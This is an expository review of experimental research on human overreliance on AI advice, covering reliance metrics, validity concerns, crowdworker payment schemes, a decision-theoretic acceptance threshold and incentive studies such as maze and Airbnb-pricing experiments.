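# Incentives, Stakes and Participant Samples in Experiments on Overreliance on AI

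## What overreliance experiments measure and how their results can mislead

Overreliance on AI means accepting an AI system's advice when it is wrong, while underreliance means rejecting advice that is right. Both errors matter wherever a person makes the final decision after seeing an AI system's suggestion, as when a doctor uses diagnostic software or a loan officer sees a predicted default. Psychologists and human-computer interaction researchers study these errors mostly through experiments, where they control when the advice is wrong and count how often people follow it anyway.

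The method comes from older research on human advice. In the judge-advisor system, which psychologists developed in the 1990s, one person (the "judge") makes an estimate, receives a second person's estimate, and then gives a final one. Experiments on AI replace the advisor with software. The judges are seldom doctors or loan officers. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people follow good advice and reject bad, and found that 20 used novices, mostly crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks through websites such as Prolific. Researchers and policymakers would like to learn what professionals will do from such experiments.

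### A typical trial

The Prolific experiment in *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) has the usual structure. Participants read a short paragraph, such as a physician's argument about ulcer rates in three countries, and made a first judgment by answering a four-option question about it without help. They then saw the question again with the AI system's recommended answer and made a final judgment by keeping or changing their choice.

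Each participant answered two batches of six such questions, with four more in between that served as a tutorial for some participants. The researchers decided beforehand that the advice in each batch would be right on four questions and misleading on two. Experiments in this field normally include planted errors, so that researchers know how many there are for participants to accept. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) simulated the AI in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They asked people to find the exit of a maze and showed them a suggestion, which in the first study was wrong for six of thirty mazes.

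Participants received a fixed £2.50 for the logic questions, plus £0.10 for each correct decision on the 16 questions, up to £1.60. The researchers had based the fixed payment on 20 minutes of work at £7.50 an hour, but people took about 32 minutes on average, which reduced it to roughly £4.70 an hour. To discourage clicking through, the researchers locked the submit button for 30 seconds on each question and hid instructions in some of the texts ("select answer B") as attention checks. The analysis excluded the 65 of 314 recruits who failed at least one check.

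The remaining 249 people ended with 56.9% of their answers correct, while the AI system was right 66.7% of the time. Overreliance can be reasonable in a task like this one, since a person who accepted every recommendation would have beaten the average participant despite accepting every planted error and being counted as completely overreliant.

### How researchers count reliance

The simplest measure is the overreliance rate, the share of wrong recommendations that people accept; Vasconcelos and colleagues use it. The switch rate is the share of cases in which a person moves to the advice, among those where it disagrees with their first judgment. It counts switches to right and wrong advice alike. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore proposed two measures that separate good switches from bad ones. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share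 of correct final judgments among cases where the person was wrong at first and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of correct final judgments among cases where the person was right at first and the advice was wrong. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) spells out both ratios case by case.

Suppose that a participant answers twenty yes-or-no questions, and that the advice is right on fifteen of them and wrong on five.

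| First judgment | AI advice | Final judgment | Number of questions | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 9 | Advice confirmed a right answer |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 4 | Switched to good advice |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 2 | Rejected good advice |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 3 | Withstood bad advice |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 1 | Gave in to bad advice |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 1 | Advice confirmed an error |

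From these answers the measures come out as follows.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Overreliance rate | 2 wrong recommendations accepted, out of 5 | 40% |
| Switch rate | 5 switches to the advice, out of 10 disagreements | 50% |
| RAIR | 4 good switches, out of 6 chances | 67% |
| RSR | 3 right answers kept, out of 4 under attack | 75% |

Papers do not always use "overreliance" for the first of these. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses it only for the fifth row of the answers, where a person drops a right answer for a wrong one. By that definition, the participant overrelied in one case out of four, or 25% (100% minus the RSR). The appendix of Raees and Papangelis divides that one case by all ten disagreements and gets 10%. The same answers can yield 40%, 25% or 10%, so a reader comparing rates across papers has to check the denominator first. Two of the 22 studies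 in the review use the term differently again, calling a switch from a wrong answer to right advice "beneficial over-reliance".

Much of the disagreement concerns the last row, where the person and the AI system make the same mistake. Schemmer and colleagues leave such cases out because, when the person's first answer, the advice and the final answer are identical, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the advice or on their own view. They add that it matters ethically whether the advice caused the error or the person would have made it anyway. The argument is sound for measurement, but advice that confirms a mistake can still do harm by removing a reason to recheck the answer, and RSR does not capture that harm.

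Leaving these cases in has a cost too, because the overreliance rate then mixes susceptibility with skill. Let *a* be the share of wrong-advice cases in which the person's first judgment is right. On yes-or-no questions a person whose own mistake matches the advice will nearly always keep it, so that

overreliance rate ≈ *a* × (1 − RSR) + (1 − *a*).

For the participant above, *a* is 0.8 and the rate is 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 = 0.40. A second participant with the same RSR of 75% who gets only 40% of those questions right unaided has a rate of 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.6 = 0.70. The second participant's rate is almost twice as high, though both keep a right answer equally often. Some of any gap between novices and experts in the plain overreliance rate may therefore arise only because novices get fewer questions right unaided.

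When participants answer with a number, such as a price or a probability, researchers use the weight of advice, which is the distance from the first estimate to the final one divided by the distance from the first estimate to the advice. For example, a person who starts at 150, receives advice of 163 and settles on 155 has a weight of 5/13, or 0.38 (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2022). Raees and Papangelis print the fraction upside down, which would give 2.6. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it fully. Himmelstein and Budescu note that the mean in advice research generally is commonly between 0.2 and 0.3, so people tend to give their own first estimate more weight than the advice. Like the switch rate, the weight of advice can show overreliance only if researchers calculate it separately for bad advice.

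None of these rates reflects how much people lose by a mistake. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, measure reliance by lost payoff. One part of the loss comes from following the AI system too often or too seldom overall, and the other from following it on the wrong occasions. They reanalysed an older experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, in which people were helped by either a heatmap over the text or a statement of the AI's accuracy. Both forms of help led to similar losses of the first kind, but people who were told the accuracy had smaller losses of the second kind, a difference that an acceptance rate would not have shown.

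### Four kinds of validity

A correct result can still mislead readers about what caused it, what it measures or where else it holds. Methodologists classify these problems by the type of validity they threaten. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) adapts the standard scheme of Shadish, Cook and Campbell to experiments that randomly assign people to work with or without AI.

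An experiment has internal validity if the difference between two groups comes from what the researchers varied. The guidelines warn of threats such as control groups that secretly use a chatbot. Excluding participants is another threat. He and colleagues dropped about a fifth of their recruits for failing attention checks. If one version of the interface had bored more people into failing, the remaining groups would have differed in diligence as well as interface. The four remaining groups were almost equal in size and spent similar amounts of time, which is evidence against such a difference.

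Construct validity is the extent to which a measure captures what it is meant to measure. Vasconcelos and colleagues chose mazes with four exits so that random guessing would distort their measure less. An inattentive participant who picks exits at random will choose the AI's wrong suggestion 25% of the time, which counts as overreliance even though the participant never relied on the AI. With two options, random guessing gives a rate of 50%, which is higher than the attentive participant's rate in the table.

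External validity is whether a finding holds for other people, settings, systems and outcomes. Raees and Papangelis found that participants were mostly novices, so an obvious concern is that the results may not hold for experts. The *Principles and Guidelines* recommend treating a single study as evidence about one combination of people, task and AI system, but people tend to interpret such studies much more broadly.

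Ecological validity, which many authors treat as part of external validity, is how closely the task and its surroundings resemble real work. Vasconcelos and colleagues concede that few people outside a laboratory will solve mazes with an AI system, but they chose them because mazes need no expertise and can be made as easy or hard as needed. Mazes are a reasonable choice for testing a theory of effort but a poor one for estimating how many of an AI system's wrong diagnoses hospital staff would miss. A single study rarely serves both purposes well.

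### Levels and effects

Weak external validity can do more harm when readers generalize the level of overreliance than when they generalize the effect of a design change on that level. Suppose that crowdworkers accept 40% of wrong recommendations with interface A and 25% with interface B, while clinicians accept 20% and 12%. Using the crowdworker figures to predict clinicians' overreliance would overestimate it by a factor of about two, but a hospital that used them only to choose between A and B would still choose correctly.

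The measured level of overreliance changes for reasons that have little to do with the participants' profession, such as the number of answer options, the share of planted errors and the difficulty of the questions, all of which the experimenter picks. Differences between the arms of an experiment are less sensitive to these choices, because both arms share them and some of their influence cancels out.

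An interface's effect on overreliance can still fail to transfer to other tasks or people. In the first maze study, highlighting the AI's suggested path reduced overreliance on the largest mazes (50 by 50 cells) but made no notable difference on the two smaller sizes. Such an aid might help a novice who finds the task hard but not a specialist who finds it easy. An interface also has little room to reduce overreliance among people who already catch nearly every error.

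Results can vary widely even among laboratory experiments. Schemmer and colleagues tabulated five earlier experiments on explanations that mark which features of a case drove the AI's advice. Two found that the explanations made reliance more appropriate, two found that they made it less appropriate, and one found no effect. Because the five used different tasks and measures, they are not a clean test of whether results transfer between settings. They do weaken the assumption that a change of setting will shift the results for two designs without changing which one does better.

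### How studies pay their participants

Participants are mostly paid workers, so how much they earn, and for what, is part of the experiment's design. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) examined 97 papers on human-AI decision-making with crowdworkers, published up to November 2023. Of these, 83 mention base pay, a fixed sum or hourly rate for taking part, and 52 mention a bonus. These counts include 47 papers that mention both. Eight papers mention no payment at all.

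The review also reports that 41 papers had base pay and no bonus, but its own totals give 36 (83 minus 47). The 41 matches the number of papers that mention only one of the two, 36 with base pay alone and five with a bonus alone. On the corrected count, a little over a third of the papers describe a flat fee, which pays the same for careful and careless answers. Vasconcelos and colleagues paid a flat $4 for 20 minutes by default.

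Most bonuses reward performance, usually measured as accuracy. The schemes the review quotes vary widely. One pays five cents for each correctly labelled review on top of $2.50, another pays $5 on top of $1 to anyone above 65% accuracy, and a third adds five cents for a right prediction and deducts two cents for a wrong one. A few bonuses depend on luck or on finishing a task. Authors seldom explain how they chose the amounts, and Kaur and colleagues describe the usual method as heuristic.

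Only 36 papers state a purpose for their incentives, mostly to make the experiment more realistic, and only 12 discuss how the incentives may have affected the results. The review excludes studies that recruited only students or an organisation's own staff, so its counts describe crowdwork and don't show how researchers pay other groups. They do show that payment differs between crowdwork experiments whose overreliance rates readers compare.

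### From crowdworkers to professionals

The doubt about using such experiments to predict professional behaviour rests on a short argument.

1. How much people rely on AI advice depends on their pay, on the stakes of the decision and on their ability at the task.
2. Participants in laboratory and online experiments differ from professionals in pay, stakes and ability.
3. So reliance in these experiments may differ from reliance among professionals.

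The second premise is easier to accept, but it needs some qualification. A £0.10 bonus is a much smaller stake than a patient's health. Pay differs in kind as well as amount, because salaried clinicians do not usually earn more for each correct diagnosis. In this respect, a flat fee is more like a salary than an accuracy bonus is. Differences in ability depend on the task. Crowdworkers probably solve mazes about as well as surgeons do, but they read chest X-rays far worse.

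The argument depends mostly on its first premise, which combines three empirical claims, about pay, stakes and ability, that could be true or false separately. The maze experiments provide direct evidence on pay. In a study with 114 participants, Vasconcelos and colleagues raised the reward for correct answers and overreliance fell, as they had predicted from a model in which people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from it. This evidence covers one artificial task and one range of small sums. The claim about stakes needs its own evidence, because being responsible for another person is different from being offered a larger bonus. The claim about ability is partly a matter of arithmetic, as the formula above shows, but only experiments with skilled people can settle whether they also stand by their right answers more firmly.

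Even if both premises hold, they don't show whether laboratory studies overstate or understate overreliance. High stakes may make a professional check more, but a heavy caseload may have the opposite effect. The claim that laboratory studies exaggerate overreliance therefore also requires that the differences all push the same way or that one outweighs the rest. Doubting a laboratory ranking of two interfaces requires evidence that pay, stakes or ability change the effect of the design, which is harder to find than evidence that they change the level of overreliance.

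## Pay, effort and the decision to check the AI

Checking an AI system's advice takes time and concentration. If people do it only when they expect it to be worth the effort, how often they catch wrong advice will depend on how much they earn for a right answer. *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a formula for when a person who cares only about pay and effort should accept advice. The formula is adapted from *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2020), which aimed to train AI systems that work well with people, not to explain overreliance.

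### The acceptance threshold

In the model, a person sees a case together with the AI system's advice and has two options. They can accept the advice as it stands, or ignore it and solve the case alone. Five quantities determine which option is better:

- P_AI is the probability that the advice is right. The AI system displays it as a confidence score, which the model assumes to be accurate.
- P_H is the probability that the person will be right if they solve the case.
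- γ (gamma) is the reward for a right final answer.
- β (beta) is the penalty for a wrong one, written as a positive number.
- λ (lambda) is the effort cost of solving the case, expressed in money.

Solving costs λ whether or not the answer turns out to be right, so the possible outcomes have the following values.

| Choice | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the advice | γ | −β |
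| Solve the case | γ − λ | −β − λ |

Weighting each outcome by its probability gives the expected value of accepting,

P_AI × γ − (1 − P_AI) × β = P_AI × (γ + β) − β,

and the expected value of solving,

P_H × (γ + β) − β − λ.

A rational person accepts when accepting is worth at least as much as solving. The −β appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

P_AI × (γ + β) ≥ P_H × (γ + β) − λ.

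Dividing by γ + β gives the acceptance threshold:

P_AI ≥ P_H − λ / (γ + β).

A right answer pays γ + β more than a wrong one, where γ is the reward and β is the penalty. People should accept advice that is less reliable than their own judgment as long as the gap is no larger than λ / (γ + β), their effort cost λ divided by that difference in pay. Bansal and colleagues set the reward to 1 and assume a penalty at least as large. For a person who never errs and whose effort cost is 0.5, increasing the penalty from 1 to 5 raises the minimum reliability at which they should accept advice from 0.75 to 0.92.

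Suppose someone would get 80% of cases right alone, the AI's advice is right 70% of the time, and the person would need 2 pence to make up for the effort of solving a case. Wrong answers carry no penalty.

| Reward for a right answer | Threshold | Value of accepting | Value of solving | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 pence | 0.47 | 4.2 pence | 2.8 pence | Accept |
| 20 pence | 0.70 | 14 pence | 14 pence | Either |
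| 50 pence | 0.76 | 35 pence | 38 pence | Solve |

The same person with the same ability should accept the advice every time at 6 pence and never at 50 pence.

Under a pure flat fee, pay does not depend on the answer, so γ + β is zero and the formula divides by zero. The inequality before that division still applies and reduces to 0 ≥ −λ, which is true whenever solving the task takes any effort. A participant is therefore better off accepting the advice than solving the task, however bad the advice is. Clicking an answer at random would take just as little effort, but the model leaves that option out.

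Holstein and colleagues say people overrely when they follow the AI system even though their own judgment would lead to better outcomes. By that standard, the person earning 6 pence overrelies in every case, including the 70% in which the advice is right. The usual overreliance rate would count only the 30% in which it is wrong.

The two papers also differ on whether the threshold is a problem. Holstein and colleagues see it as a misalignment of incentives, because even a rational and fully informed person will follow the less reliable judgment. Bansal and colleagues count the person's effort against the whole team's result, so for them the threshold is the policy with the best expected result. Which view is right depends on who bears the loss from errors. At the lowest reward in the example, solving reduces the expected loss by 0.6 pence but takes effort worth 2 pence, so a person who bears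 the whole loss is right to save the effort. If a patient or a defendant bears most of the loss, the decision-maker's γ + β is too small, and the decision-maker will accept advice they ought to check.

As a remedy, Holstein and colleagues propose a bonus θ (theta) for choosing to solve a case and getting it right, which they tested on 180 crowdworkers. With the bonus, the threshold becomes P_H + (θ × P_H − λ) / (γ + β), so a bonus of λ / P_H, or 2.5 pence in the example, brings it back to P_H. To set the bonus correctly, an employer would have to know λ and P_H, which Holstein and colleagues concede are hard to observe and vary between people and tasks.

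### What higher pay should change

As γ + β grows, the threshold rises towards P_H but never passes it. Higher pay should therefore make people reject more of the advice that is worse than their own judgment. It should not change how they respond to advice that is better than their own judgment, because anyone with a positive effort cost accepts that advice at any level of pay.

An accuracy bonus may fail to reduce overreliance when an AI system is more accurate than the participants and they cannot tell its good advice from its bad. They should then accept all of its advice, however large the bonus is. The logic questions used by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju probably came close to this situation.

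In this model, higher pay can increase acceptance of good advice only if people enjoy solving the cases. Vasconcelos and colleagues report that some of their participants enjoyed the mazes. For such people, λ is negative and the threshold lies above P_H. If the person in the example would give up 2 pence for the pleasure of solving a case, their threshold at a reward of 6 pence would be 1.13, so they would reject even advice that is always right. At 50 pence it would be 0.84, and they would accept advice that is right 90% of the time. Higher pay therefore moves the threshold towards P_H whether λ is positive or negative, which should reduce both overreliance and underreliance. Holstein and colleagues exclude the negative case by assuming that λ is positive.

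Each person has a sharp threshold, but a group's acceptance rate can change gradually because effort costs differ. Suppose effort costs are spread evenly between 0 and 10 pence per case in a group whose members are all as accurate as the person in the example. Each member accepts the advice if their effort cost exceeds a tenth of the reward. With a reward of 6 pence, 94% of the group accept, and with a reward of 50 pence, half do. A reader who saw the two rates without the payments might conclude that they came from groups that differed in skill or trust.

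### Choice, bias and limited attention

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that overreliance is a strategic choice, in contrast to explanations that attribute it to how the mind works. One such explanation comes from dual-process theory, which distinguishes fast, intuitive thinking from slow, deliberate thinking. On this view, people accept the AI system's answer as a mental shortcut. Another is anchoring, in which a person's judgment stays close to a suggestion they have already seen. A third possibility is that people's attention is limited, so they miss some errors even when they try hard.

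These explanations lead to different expectations about what happens when accuracy pays more.

| Explanation | Time spent per case | Wrong advice accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic choice | Rises | Falls, if solving or checking can beat the advice |
| Anchoring | May rise | Changes little, because the extra thinking starts from the advice |
| Limited attention | Rises up to a limit | Falls at first, then levels off |

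Overreliance fell when Vasconcelos and colleagues raised the reward, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it is inevitable. They also cite everyday behaviour, such as people rarely sending an automatically suggested reply to an important email from their boss. But a fall between two levels of pay is consistent with both choice and limited attention. Separating the two would require testing several levels of pay to see whether overreliance stops falling. Even if it did, the extra money might still have been too little to make the effort worthwhile.

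The explanations are also compatible. Deliberate thinking can override intuition, and money may be one of the things that prompts it. Some evidence for the bias view comes from studies that reduced overreliance with cognitive forcing functions, design features that make people think, such as a delay before an explanation appears. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that these features work by making reliance on the AI take more time or effort.

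If researchers can assign costs after seeing the results, a theory of costs and benefits can fit almost anything, so it needs a separate measurement of effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues tried to measure effort by letting people choose between mazes with only the AI system's suggestion, for 100 credits, and mazes that also had an explanation, for fewer credits. They adjusted the lower offer after each choice to find the point where a person would be indifferent. People gave up about 19 credits more for a path highlighted on the maze than for the same path written in words ("left, up, right"), a difference worth just under two cents per maze. In a separate experiment, the written paths led to more overreliance than the highlighted ones, as the theory predicts. The method measures how much people value an easier check, not λ, the cost of solving the whole maze.

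### How well the assumptions hold

Vasconcelos and colleagues paid a flat fee in most of their maze experiments, and participants still rejected some wrong suggestions. This contradicts the model, which, taken literally, implies that people on a flat fee will accept everything. In one version, the AI system's path turned blue after it had illegally crossed a wall, and the 15 people who saw it accepted no wrong suggestions. An error that is visible at a glance takes almost no effort to catch, so even a weak motive is enough, but participants must have had some motive that the fee did not provide.

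Fear of rejection may be one reason workers take care, because crowdwork platforms let the people who post tasks refuse to pay for bad work. *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015) found that workers did better work when they had to guess what would be acceptable than when the researchers guaranteed the base payment. With a guaranteed payment *p*, a worker's utility is *p* − *c*(*q*), where *c*(*q*) is the cost of producing work of quality *q*, so the worker does best by keeping that cost as low as possible. Without the guarantee, the expected payment is *p* times the chance of receiving it, which rises with quality. Suppose a worker expects £2 for 30 decisions and believes that care raises the chance of payment from 90% to 100%. Care is then worth 20 pence in total, or about 0.7 pence per decision, which would not cover an effort cost of 2 pence per decision.

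Rejections can also exclude a worker from future jobs, since many studies admit only people with high approval ratings (at least 95% in the maze experiments). But fear of rejection may not make workers look for the AI system's errors. If they believe that only a failed attention check leads to rejection, the fear gives them a reason to read instructions carefully, but not to check the advice.

Many people also want to be right, a motive the model can include as an addition to γ. If the person in the example values a right answer at 10 pence for its own sake, their threshold under a flat fee is 0.60. A 6 pence bonus raises it only to 0.68, whereas the same bonus moves a person without this motive from accepting everything to a threshold of 0.47. A small bonus should therefore matter less to people who already care about the answer, which is one reason a bonus effect among crowdworkers may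 not carry over to professionals.

Higher pay would help people who misjudge their own ability only if it led them to find out how good they are. The threshold depends on what people think their accuracy, P_H, is, and they rarely know it. If the person who gets 80% right believes they get 60%, no reward will raise their threshold above 0.60, and they will always accept advice that is right 70% of the time. Bansal and colleagues also assume that a person is equally accurate on every case, although most people find some cases easier than others. The confidence score can be misleading too. The researchers warn that their policy of trusting confident advice could be dangerous in practice, because an AI system can fail in unexpected ways when conditions change.

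The choice between accepting the AI system's advice and solving the task alone leaves out a third option, which is to check part of the advice, for instance by following the system's path through a maze until it hits a wall. Suppose a quick check takes effort worth 1 pence and raises the chance of a right final answer to 88%. At a reward of 6 pence, checking is worth 4.3 pence after subtracting the effort, slightly more than accepting (4.2) and more than solving (2.8). At 50 pence, checking is worth 43 pence, against 35 for accepting and 38 for solving. So even at the lower reward, a person who would never solve the case alone has a reason to check the advice.

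Partial checking may explain why higher rewards worked in the mazes. In pilot tests, people working alone solved 83.5% of the mazes, and Vasconcelos and colleagues set the AI system's accuracy at 80%. Solving a maze alone instead of accepting the AI's answer would therefore have raised the chance of being right by 3.5 percentage points. Even at the higher reward of 50 cents per maze, that gain was worth less than 2 cents, a poor return for solving one of the largest mazes. Participants did not know these figures, but with so little to gain, those who responded to the reward were probably either checking the AI's suggestions or misjudging the odds.

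The effort of checking may also explain why explanations failed to reduce overreliance in some experiments. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that verifying an explanation often takes about as much effort as the task itself. For example, reading an AI system's argument about a text can be as much work as answering the question about the text.

### When accepting wrong advice counts as a mistake

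If accepting can be the sensible choice, a count of accepted errors does not show that people decided badly. In *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025) similarly argue that researchers in any decision experiment may call behaviour biased only if they gave participants enough information for a perfectly rational person to work out the best decision. Someone who takes an umbrella because the forecast gives a 70% chance of rain has decided well, even if the day stays dry.

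By this standard, participants must know the possible outcomes, the actions they can take and how the information they see relates to the truth (for instance, how often this kind of advice is right). They must also know the scoring rule, which assigns a payoff to every combination of action and outcome. Researchers should state the scoring rule even if they pay no bonus, because participants otherwise have to guess what counts as a good answer.

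Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions published between 2018 and 2021. Of these, 39 evaluated how well people decided, and all 39 drew conclusions about flaws such as overreliance or underreliance. Only 10 gave participants enough information to decide well in at least one condition, and only seven judged the answers by the same scoring rule that set participants' pay. Fourteen paid a flat fee, so their participants had no financial reason to meet the standard they were judged by.

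When researchers pay participants by one rule and evaluate their decisions by another, a good decision can look like an error. In one of the paper's examples, participants decide whether to book a flight that may be delayed.

| Decision | Flight on time | Flight delayed |
|---|---|---|
| Book | +$0.50 | −$1.00 |
| Do not book | −$0.50 | +$0.80 |

Suppose an AI predicts with 60% confidence that a flight will be on time. Booking the flight loses 10 cents on average and declining earns 2 cents, so a participant who understands the payoffs will decline. If the flight leaves on time, a researcher who scores answers for accuracy will record that the participant rejected correct advice and call this underreliance.

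Hullman and colleagues argue that people outside the laboratory have goals of their own, which they do not bring to an artificial task. They therefore reject the idea that a vague task is closer to real life because doctors and judges have no payoff table either. Participants given a vague task each guess what the researchers want, and differences among their guesses tell us little about differences in real goals.

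Hullman and colleagues accept that a randomized experiment without stated payoffs can show that an AI aid made people more accurate, but it cannot show that people decided badly with the information they had. Most comparisons between interfaces therefore remain valid, and the overreliance rate remains useful as a description. For example, a hospital that wants to know how many wrong AI diagnoses its staff accept needs the rate whether or not the staff are to blame.

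Hullman and colleagues' standard leaves out effort, because its ideal decision-maker takes in all the information effortlessly. A participant who skips a check that takes more effort than the extra pay is worth loses money by this standard, although skipping was right by the acceptance threshold. Hullman and colleagues partly deal with the problem by recommending that researchers calculate, before running a study, whether participants would gain enough from the information to make consulting it worthwhile. If an ideal participant would gain a penny per case, researchers can't reasonably expect real participants to spend a minute on each.

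### What a proper scoring rule adds

Whether people accept or reject advice reveals little about why. They may accept it because they think the AI system is probably right, or because checking is not worth the effort. Researchers can separate these reasons by also asking people how likely the advice is to be right and paying them for accurate estimates. The payment should follow a proper scoring rule, under which people earn the most on average by reporting what they believe.

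The best-known example is the quadratic rule, also called the Brier rule. If *r* is the reported probability that the advice is right, the rule might pay 10 × (1 − (1 − *r*)²) pence when the advice is right and 10 × (1 − *r*²) pence when it is wrong. A simpler rule would pay 10 × *r* pence when the advice is right and 10 × (1 − *r*) pence when it is wrong. The table gives average earnings for someone who believes the probability is 70%.

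| Reported probability | Quadratic rule | Simpler rule |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.5 pence | 5.0 pence |
| 60% | 7.8 pence | 5.4 pence |
| 70% | 7.9 pence | 5.8 pence |
| 100% | 7.0 pence | 7.0 pence |

Under the quadratic rule, people earn the most by reporting their confidence honestly. The simpler rule rewards them for claiming to be certain, so a researcher who used it could mistake a sensible response to the payment for blind trust in the AI.

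*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024), an earlier version of the argument, recommends collecting such beliefs whenever a task asks for a decision, since a yes-or-no choice shows only which side of a threshold a belief falls on. For overreliance, the useful beliefs are participants' estimates of the AI system's accuracy (P_AI) and their own (P_H). Someone who puts the AI system at 70% and themselves at 80%, but still accepts its advice, is probably saving effort, and higher pay may change their behaviour. Someone who puts the AI system at 90% when it is right 70% of the time overestimates its accuracy and needs better information rather than higher pay.

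Proper scoring rules have practical limits. The incentive for precision is weak, since reporting 60% instead of 70% costs only 0.1 pence in the table. Hullman and colleagues acknowledge that participants can find the rules hard to interpret, even if the rules reward honesty in theory. Asking for a probability may also make people think harder about the advice, and so change the reliance that the experiment is meant to measure.

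## Bonuses for accuracy and for independent work

Two older experiments suggested that higher pay can put people off advice that is better than their own judgment, although by the logic of the acceptance threshold it should not. Arkes, Dawes and Christensen (1986), in *Factors influencing the use of a decision rule in a probabilistic task*, studied when people follow a fixed rule for making predictions, and Ashton studied a similar question in 1990. Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues, in *Incentives, Framing, and Trust in AI*, describe the two results as a paradox. Money undermined the benefit of the algorithm, apparently because it encouraged people to put unproductive effort into their own judgment.

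Paying people for accuracy can make them try harder and do worse on a probabilistic task, because even the best rule is sometimes wrong and thinking harder may not show when. Suppose a rule for yes-or-no questions is right 70% of the time. Someone on a flat fee follows it every time and gets 70% right. Someone paid for each right answer studies every case for signs that the rule is about to fail. If the signs are worthless and this person overrules the rule on 30% of cases, they will get 58% right (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

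The threshold is the same if people overrate their own accuracy. Suppose the person in the threshold example, whose effort cost is 2 pence per case, believes they get 80% right but would really get 58%. They still follow the rule at 6 pence per right answer and reject it at 50 pence, but at 50 pence they now earn about 27 pence per case after effort, instead of the 35 they would have earned by following it.

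Economists presume that people in experiments work harder and more effectively when good answers pay more, while psychologists tend to believe that most people try hard enough without payment and that extra effort does not always help. Laboratories that pay participants differently may get different results from the same task. In *How different types of participant payments alter task performance*, Brase (2009) gave 704 people versions of a statistical reasoning problem and pointed to signs that payment explained some differences between studies that researchers had thought theoretically important. Yin, Chen and Sun (2013) found that the size of a bonus alone changed neither the quality of crowdworkers' work nor their effort.

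### Higher pay and good advice

In *Incentives, Framing, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues, 2026), 1,489 participants, about 25 years old on average, estimated the nightly prices of ten Airbnb apartments in Vienna. About two-thirds made a first estimate, saw an algorithm's prediction and then gave a final estimate, while the rest worked without advice. Some participants received a fixed payment, some earned more for accurate estimates, and others competed in a tournament, where pay depended on doing better than other participants.

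Individual performance pay and tournament pay both led people to spend more time and to rely more on the advice than fixed pay did. Individual performance pay raised the weight of advice by 0.14 on the first apartment and by 0.09 on the later ones. Tournament pay raised it by 0.05 to 0.07, though the increase on the first apartment could be due to chance.

These figures are for participants who read a plain description of the algorithm. Others read that its prediction also drew on the advice of five pricing experts, which raised the weight by 0.09 on the first apartment among people on fixed pay. Performance pay added only about 0.03 more, so it seems to have mattered less when people already had a reason to take the advice seriously.

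In a regression that predicts an apartment's true price, the algorithm's estimate gets about sixteen times as much weight as the participant's own first estimate. Participants should therefore have moved almost all the way to the advice, much further than they typically did. The incentives correctly pushed them toward it, whereas incentives in the 1986 and 1990 experiments pushed participants in the wrong direction.

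It is less clear that incentives made anyone more accurate. The study's early abstract claimed that incentives improved performance with and without advice, but Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues (2024) dropped this claim from the working paper, and their regressions show no reliable gain among people who had advice. Part of the reason is that the change in reliance was small. Receiving advice reduced the average pricing error by about 20, while a 0.1 higher weight of advice was associated with an error only about 0.3 lower in the same units.

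Participants who received advice spent six or seven seconds longer on each apartment when they had an incentive, and nearly all of that extra time came before they saw the prediction. The extra effort did not make their first estimates more accurate, so it was as unproductive as in the older experiments, but these participants did not stick to the estimates they had worked on.

Greater reliance under higher pay is hard to reconcile with the threshold model, because the advice was better than people's own judgment. But participants had to make a first estimate anyway, so taking the advice did not save them that effort. Something else must have kept them from relying on it more, such as attachment to their own estimate or overconfidence in it. Money can outweigh attachment, but it cannot by itself correct overconfidence. Performance pay raised the weight people gave to advice by 0.15 among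 those not classed as overconfident and by 0.08 among those who were. This fits the explanation, although the difference between the groups may be due to chance.

### Higher pay and wrong advice

Greiner and colleagues measured how far people moved towards advice that was usually good, while Vasconcelos and colleagues tested whether pay helps people reject wrong advice. Their 114 participants solved only the largest mazes, half of them with just the AI's suggested exit and half with its path highlighted too. Each person did half the mazes for 1 cent per right answer and the other half for 50 cents, in random order. The procedure implies eight mazes in each half, so a perfect score earned 8 cents at the lower rate and $4.00 at the higher.

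The higher reward lowered acceptance of wrong suggestions by an estimated 0.93 (95% credible interval 0.41 to 1.46). If these numbers are log-odds, as the size of other estimates in the paper suggests, the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion were about 2.5 times as high at 1 cent as at the higher reward. Someone who accepted 40% of wrong suggestions at the higher reward would then accept about 63% at 1 cent. On the same scale, the highlighted path made a difference of 2.47, so making errors easier to spot reduced overreliance more than a fifty-fold increase in the reward did.

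Each person saw only about two wrong suggestions at each pay level, so individual overreliance rates are very rough, although the group as a whole made more than 200 decisions about wrong suggestions at each level. A bigger concern is that every participant worked at both pay levels. They could save their effort for the mazes that paid well, and those who started at 50 cents may have found 1 cent hardly worth working for. The preregistered plan of Vasconcelos and colleagues did not mention splitting the mazes into a low-paid and a high-paid half. The comparison also covers only wrong suggestions, and higher pay may have led people to reject more correct ones.

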